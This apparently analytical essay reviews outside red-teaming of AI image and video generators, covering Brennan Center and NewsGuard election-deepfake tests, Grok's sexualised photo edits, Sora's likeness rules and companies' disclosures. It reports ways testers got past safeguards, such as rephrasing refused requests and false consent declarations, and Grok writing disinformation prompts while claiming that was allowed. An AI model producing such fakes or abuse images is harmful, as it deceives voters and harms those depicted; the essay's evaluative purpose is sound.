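One bad picture is weak evidence that a red-teaming exercise was poor, because tools that make billions of pictures a week will produce some that break the developer's rules, however well the developer tested them. A failure is stronger evidence if anyone can reproduce it with an ordinary request, or if it happens far more often than expected from the developer's figures.

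| What happened | How an outsider can recognise it | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the harm | The published list of harms or features leaves it out | The list |
| The developer knew about the harm and accepted it | A system card names the risk, or the rules allow the output | The product, or the decision to release it |
| A fix decayed | The product used to refuse the same request | How often it repeats old tests |
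| Nobody foresaw the use | No earlier product, complaint or incident points to it | How it looks for new uses after launch |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer missed a harm or accepted it, because companies rarely publish the problems they have decided to accept. Outsiders should also be skeptical of claims that nobody foresaw a use, especially if it was already common on rival products.

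### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools from February to August, ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study. The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, such as that voting machines were rigged, drawing on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even under pressure.

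The researchers then tried to make fake evidence for the same kinds of claims. They asked the major chatbots to write a hundred prompts that would work in any image, video or audio tool. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says that most of the chatbots refused but Grok wrote the prompts. Grok's reply included the statement that election disinformation wasn't a disallowed activity. Norden thinks it was relying on its system prompts, the standing instructions published by its developer, xAI. In a later run, Grok no longer gave this reason but still wrote the prompts.

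Every media tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. One picture showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. The tools also produced a government memo, on official-looking letterhead, that reported millions of ineligible voters.

In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported on a rerun of the spring tests with six image generators. Only OpenAI had clearly improved. The table combines that account with details from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

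| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Consistently made cartoons instead |
| Gemini (Google) | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

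OpenAI's solution is good because a cartoon of ballot fraud is unlikely to fool anyone, but a satirist can still use it. OpenAI had also made two versions of ChatGPT apply its policy more consistently. In the spring, the researchers found that people could sometimes undo a protection by moving between versions or products.

Meta AI's fake executive order looks like a fix that stopped working, but one request isn't enough to prove it, because Meta AI might also have made the order in April if the researchers had asked ten times. Gemini's missing watermark is easier to interpret, because generators don't usually stop marking their pictures by chance. Google probably chose to remove the visible mark, accepting that viewers would find its fakes harder to recognise.

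The invisible mark helps only people who have a tool that can read it. When the researchers showed chatbots the fake pictures and asked whether they were real, most got it wrong, even with pictures they had made themselves. Since 2 August, a California law has required companies to put data about origin into the pictures their tools generate, and to offer free detection tools. The chatbots still failed a follow-up test after the law took effect. Norden told Hendrix that the law doesn't require one company's tool to read another's data.

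All six chatbots could explain why a claim of mass voter fraud was false, but every media tool would help illustrate such a claim. This difference suggests that developers had concentrated on text. A company that tested for election disinformation only in text could truthfully say it had tested for this harm and still miss the failures the Brennan Center found.

### Why another test of OpenAI's generator went badly

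NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a much worse result for OpenAI in the same month. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* found that the generator also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, carrying false claims about European leaders.

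The Brennan Center's examples concern ballots, official documents and voting, while NewsGuard's October test concerned candidates, so the two findings don't conflict. OpenAI could have become stricter about the first three and stayed lenient about candidates.

OpenAI's own figures are harder to reconcile with NewsGuard's. In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, at most 0.71% of hostile political prompts ended with the tool showing a picture that broke OpenAI's policy. NewsGuard instead counted pictures that spread a false claim. OpenAI's policy has allowed many pictures of adult public figures since 2025, so a fake picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation may fail NewsGuard's test and pass OpenAI's.

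If that explains most of the gap, OpenAI knowingly accepted some fakes of politicians when it loosened the rule. That may be defensible for obvious satire, but it means a low failure rate gives voters little reassurance. OpenAI could clear this up by running NewsGuard's requests itself and publishing which of the resulting pictures it considers acceptable.

An earlier NewsGuard test used 20 prompts based on false news stories. Grok made supporting pictures for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E for 2. OpenAI's rate rose from 10% in this test to 80% in the later one, but the prompts were different, so the rise doesn't measure how much its protection has changed. Comparing the generators within the earlier test is more useful because they were given the same prompts. The 95% Wilson interval is about 3% to 30% for DALL·E and 58% to 92% for Grok, so the difference is unlikely to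 be due to chance, even with only 20 prompts.

These problems existed two years before the Brennan Center's study. *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested four generators with 40 prompts each before the 2024 presidential election and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%, compared with about a third for the other three combined. Three of the four products had specific policies on election disinformation, so their developers had already identified the harm.

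An outsider can conclude from these tests that the generators' safeguards were weak, but not that the pictures changed any votes, because none of the tests measures harm to an election. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, with X accounting for 57% of the confirmed instances, according to EconoTimes. But the count includes claims that may have had nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't show how many voters saw the claims or changed their minds.

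### Grok's edited photographs

People had already used Grok to cause harm on a large scale before regulators began to investigate. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make those people appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the victims included children, and that some pictures showed them in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

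Vergnolle says Grok made "at least" 23,000 child abuse images. That figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of children over 11 days. It isn't a minimum, and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM. But even if the true number were a tenth as large, Grok would have made more than 200 such images a day, too many to dismiss as a rare accident.

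X first responded by warning users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from early January that threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. In mid-January, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Reuters checked this fix by having its reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another. It reported in early February that Grok had still sexualised the pictures in most attempts, even when the reporters said that the person pictured didn't consent. This was a sensible way to test for the failure because it didn't expose strangers to it. The reporters began soon after X's announcement, so the fix was inadequate from the start rather than weakening over time.

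To judge xAI's testing before launch, an outsider would need to know whether anyone there had tried to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph with the editing feature, and what happened. If nobody had, the exercise missed a serious risk, and if testers had managed to make one, someone at the company chose to launch anyway. xAI can't plausibly argue that nobody foresaw the misuse, because people had been making fake nudes with other apps for years. Grok's published system prompts don't settle the matter, since a rule against an activity doesn't show that anyone tested whether the rule works.

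Regulators are better placed than journalists to find out, because they can demand internal records. In the UK, Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) attributes the inquiry to widespread reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors. Ofcom (2026) issued another update on the investigation in October.

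In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned other technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures should help limit the damage after someone has made an image, but they do less to stop someone from making it, which depends on the generator.

The European Commission is investigating the Grok case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle argues that these rules should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of existing rules. The case gives some reason for both. A platform's risk assessment should cover how quickly an edited picture can spread through its feed, but some nudification tools have no feed, and the new European ban can apply to those.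 Neither law will prevent much harm if regulators take years to examine the records. For future red teams, the most useful result of the investigations would be a public account of what xAI tested and what it knew when it launched the feature.

### Sora after its launch

OpenAI was more careful with Sora 2, which it launched with limits on public figures and on uploaded pictures of people, but it soon had to change its rules on using people's likenesses. One dispute was over historical figures, who could no longer give or refuse consent. OpenAI allowed videos of them, and some users made disrespectful ones of Martin Luther King Jr. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask to have those figures excluded.

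A red team could have anticipated this complaint by listing the people depicted and asking how each would object. Living people could refuse to opt in, but the launch rules gave no comparable control to relatives of the dead, who might be just as upset by a humiliating video.

Outside tests also found that Sora could produce fake news videos. For NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora*, analysts asked for videos supporting 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian influence operations. If Sora refused, they rephrased the request at most twice. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an apparent presenter reading the false claim. Another showed people in the UK reacting to an "ID Check" app that had supposedly appeared on their phones.

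OpenAI's published tests could easily have missed these videos. An invented presenter has no real person's likeness, and a false report about a phone app contains no violence or sexual content and may not count as political persuasion. OpenAI knew that its classifiers would struggle with such deception and accepted the remaining risk, relying partly on watermarks, but NewsGuard's analysts found the visible watermark easy to remove.

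By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had loosened one of the main launch limits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone pictured had consented. These videos had stricter limits than those made with the opt-in likeness feature, which OpenAI had renamed from "cameo" to "characters". Pictures of children had stricter limits still, and all videos made from photographs of people carried a watermark when shared.

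This change let a woman animate a picture of her grandparents, but it made the protection depend partly on users' honesty. Four of the six voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports had tested a year earlier relied on a similar declaration, and its researchers easily got past it. OpenAI's other limits may have stopped most abuse, but the page gives no failure rates, so readers can't judge whether testing supported the change.

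People who had opted in gained the option of a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. OpenAI also blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists and accepted takedown requests from creators. It acknowledged that for audio "perfect protections are difficult".

OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after publishing these rules. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice on the page, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that it considered Sora unsafe or that the likeness disputes forced the withdrawal. With Sora unavailable, outsiders can't rerun NewsGuard's requests to see whether the later safeguards worked better.

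### What companies disclose

Outsiders could sort failures more confidently if developers described their exercises in comparable ways. The table below covers one document from each of four companies: OpenAI's Sora 2 system card, Google's Veo 3 technical report, the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team, and xAI's published system prompts for Grok.

| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | xAI |
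|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Outside testers and apparently staff, without numbers | Specialist staff and recruited participants | The company's AI red team | None described |
| Hours | Not given | Not given | Not given, but more than 80 operations from 2021 to October 2024 | Not given |
| Instructions | Areas to explore | Subjects to test | Methods used in selected cases | Rules for Grok, none for testers |
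| Categories | Listed by type of content | Listed by type of harm | Broad groups, security and safety | Disallowed activities |
| Rates | Harmful videos caught and harmless ones passed | None for harmful content | None for individual products | None |
| Unresolved findings | A general warning that some violations will get through | A skew towards lighter skin, without its size | No list by product | None |

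The documents have different purposes, so the table isn't a ranking. Microsoft's paper teaches other red teams how to work, and it couldn't easily disclose the weaknesses of more than 100 products. System prompts are instructions to a model and would be an odd place for test results, but they still helped outsiders. Norden's team could connect Grok's behaviour to a gap in its written rules.

OpenAI's card is the most informative about rates, but rates aren't enough. It reports how often the checks caught sexual videos, but not what the testers had to do to get one or how long they tried. Feffer and colleagues' study of instructions gives a reason to ask for these details, since the wording of a brief can change what testers find. The March page on Sora is much less helpful, because OpenAI writes there that it "red teamed to explore novel risks" but doesn't describe the testers or what they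 found.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that reviewed six social media platforms before the midterms, reached a similar conclusion about their AI features. It found that companies disclose little about how these features work or how they test them, and that researchers have little or no access, EconoTimes reports.

Of the six rows, unresolved findings would help outsiders most. A company could publish a short list of the harms it had found and not fully fixed, without describing how to produce them. If one of those harms later occurred, people could see that the red team had found it and direct their questions to whoever approved the launch. However, the list could be used against the company in court or help attackers choose a target. Broad wording would make the list less useful to attackers, but probably only a legal duty on every competitor to publish would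 get companies to accept the legal risk.

### The charge of security theater

Security theater means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and other researchers applied the term to AI in a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found that exercises differed widely in their purpose, the system tested, the people and methods involved, and the decisions that followed. They accepted that red-teaming could be valuable, but argued that companies and governments came close to security theater when they offered it as an answer to every risk.

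Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that people have good reason to be sceptical about current red-teaming. The last of their eight lessons is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". They want to make misuse more expensive, which doesn't require finding every fault. The two sides therefore agree on more than the word "theater" suggests, and both would reject a press release that cited a red-teaming exercise as proof that a product is safe.

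The critics can point to Sora's March page, which mentions that red-teaming took place but includes nothing that would help readers judge it. Meta AI's fake executive order also supports their argument, because an exercise in April would have recorded a refusal that no longer protected anyone in October. Grok's edited photographs would be their strongest example if investigators find that xAI tested the feature and ignored the result. If investigators find that xAI never tested it, the case shows the harm of skipping red-teaming but is little evidence of whether red-teaming works.

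The practitioners have evidence too. Before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI's testers heard it imitate a user's voice, and the company added a check that blocked such imitation. ChatGPT's election pictures also improved between the Brennan Center's two rounds of testing. Norden told Hendrix that his team contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study, and that those that had replied were willing to talk. OpenAI may have acted on the findings or already been planning the change. Either way, the second round made it possible to confirm the improvement, which a single exercise before launch couldn't have done.

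Grok's editing feature also supports the idea that people make more abusive images when doing so takes less effort and money. People could make fake nudes before the feature existed, but they had to find a tool and often pay for it. X offered one to millions of people who were already looking at other users' photographs, and that convenience probably increased the amount of abuse.

If the goal is to make forbidden results harder to get, red teams should measure the effort required. They could ask people with no special skill to try for one, using lawful material and consenting volunteers, and record how many minutes and attempts it takes before and after a fix. A success rate alone doesn't capture this. NewsGuard's analysts allowed themselves only two new phrasings after each refusal by Sora, so the videos they got took little effort to make. If a fix raises the number of attempts from two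 to 200, it will probably deter a bored teenager, but a paid propagandist may automate the attempts.
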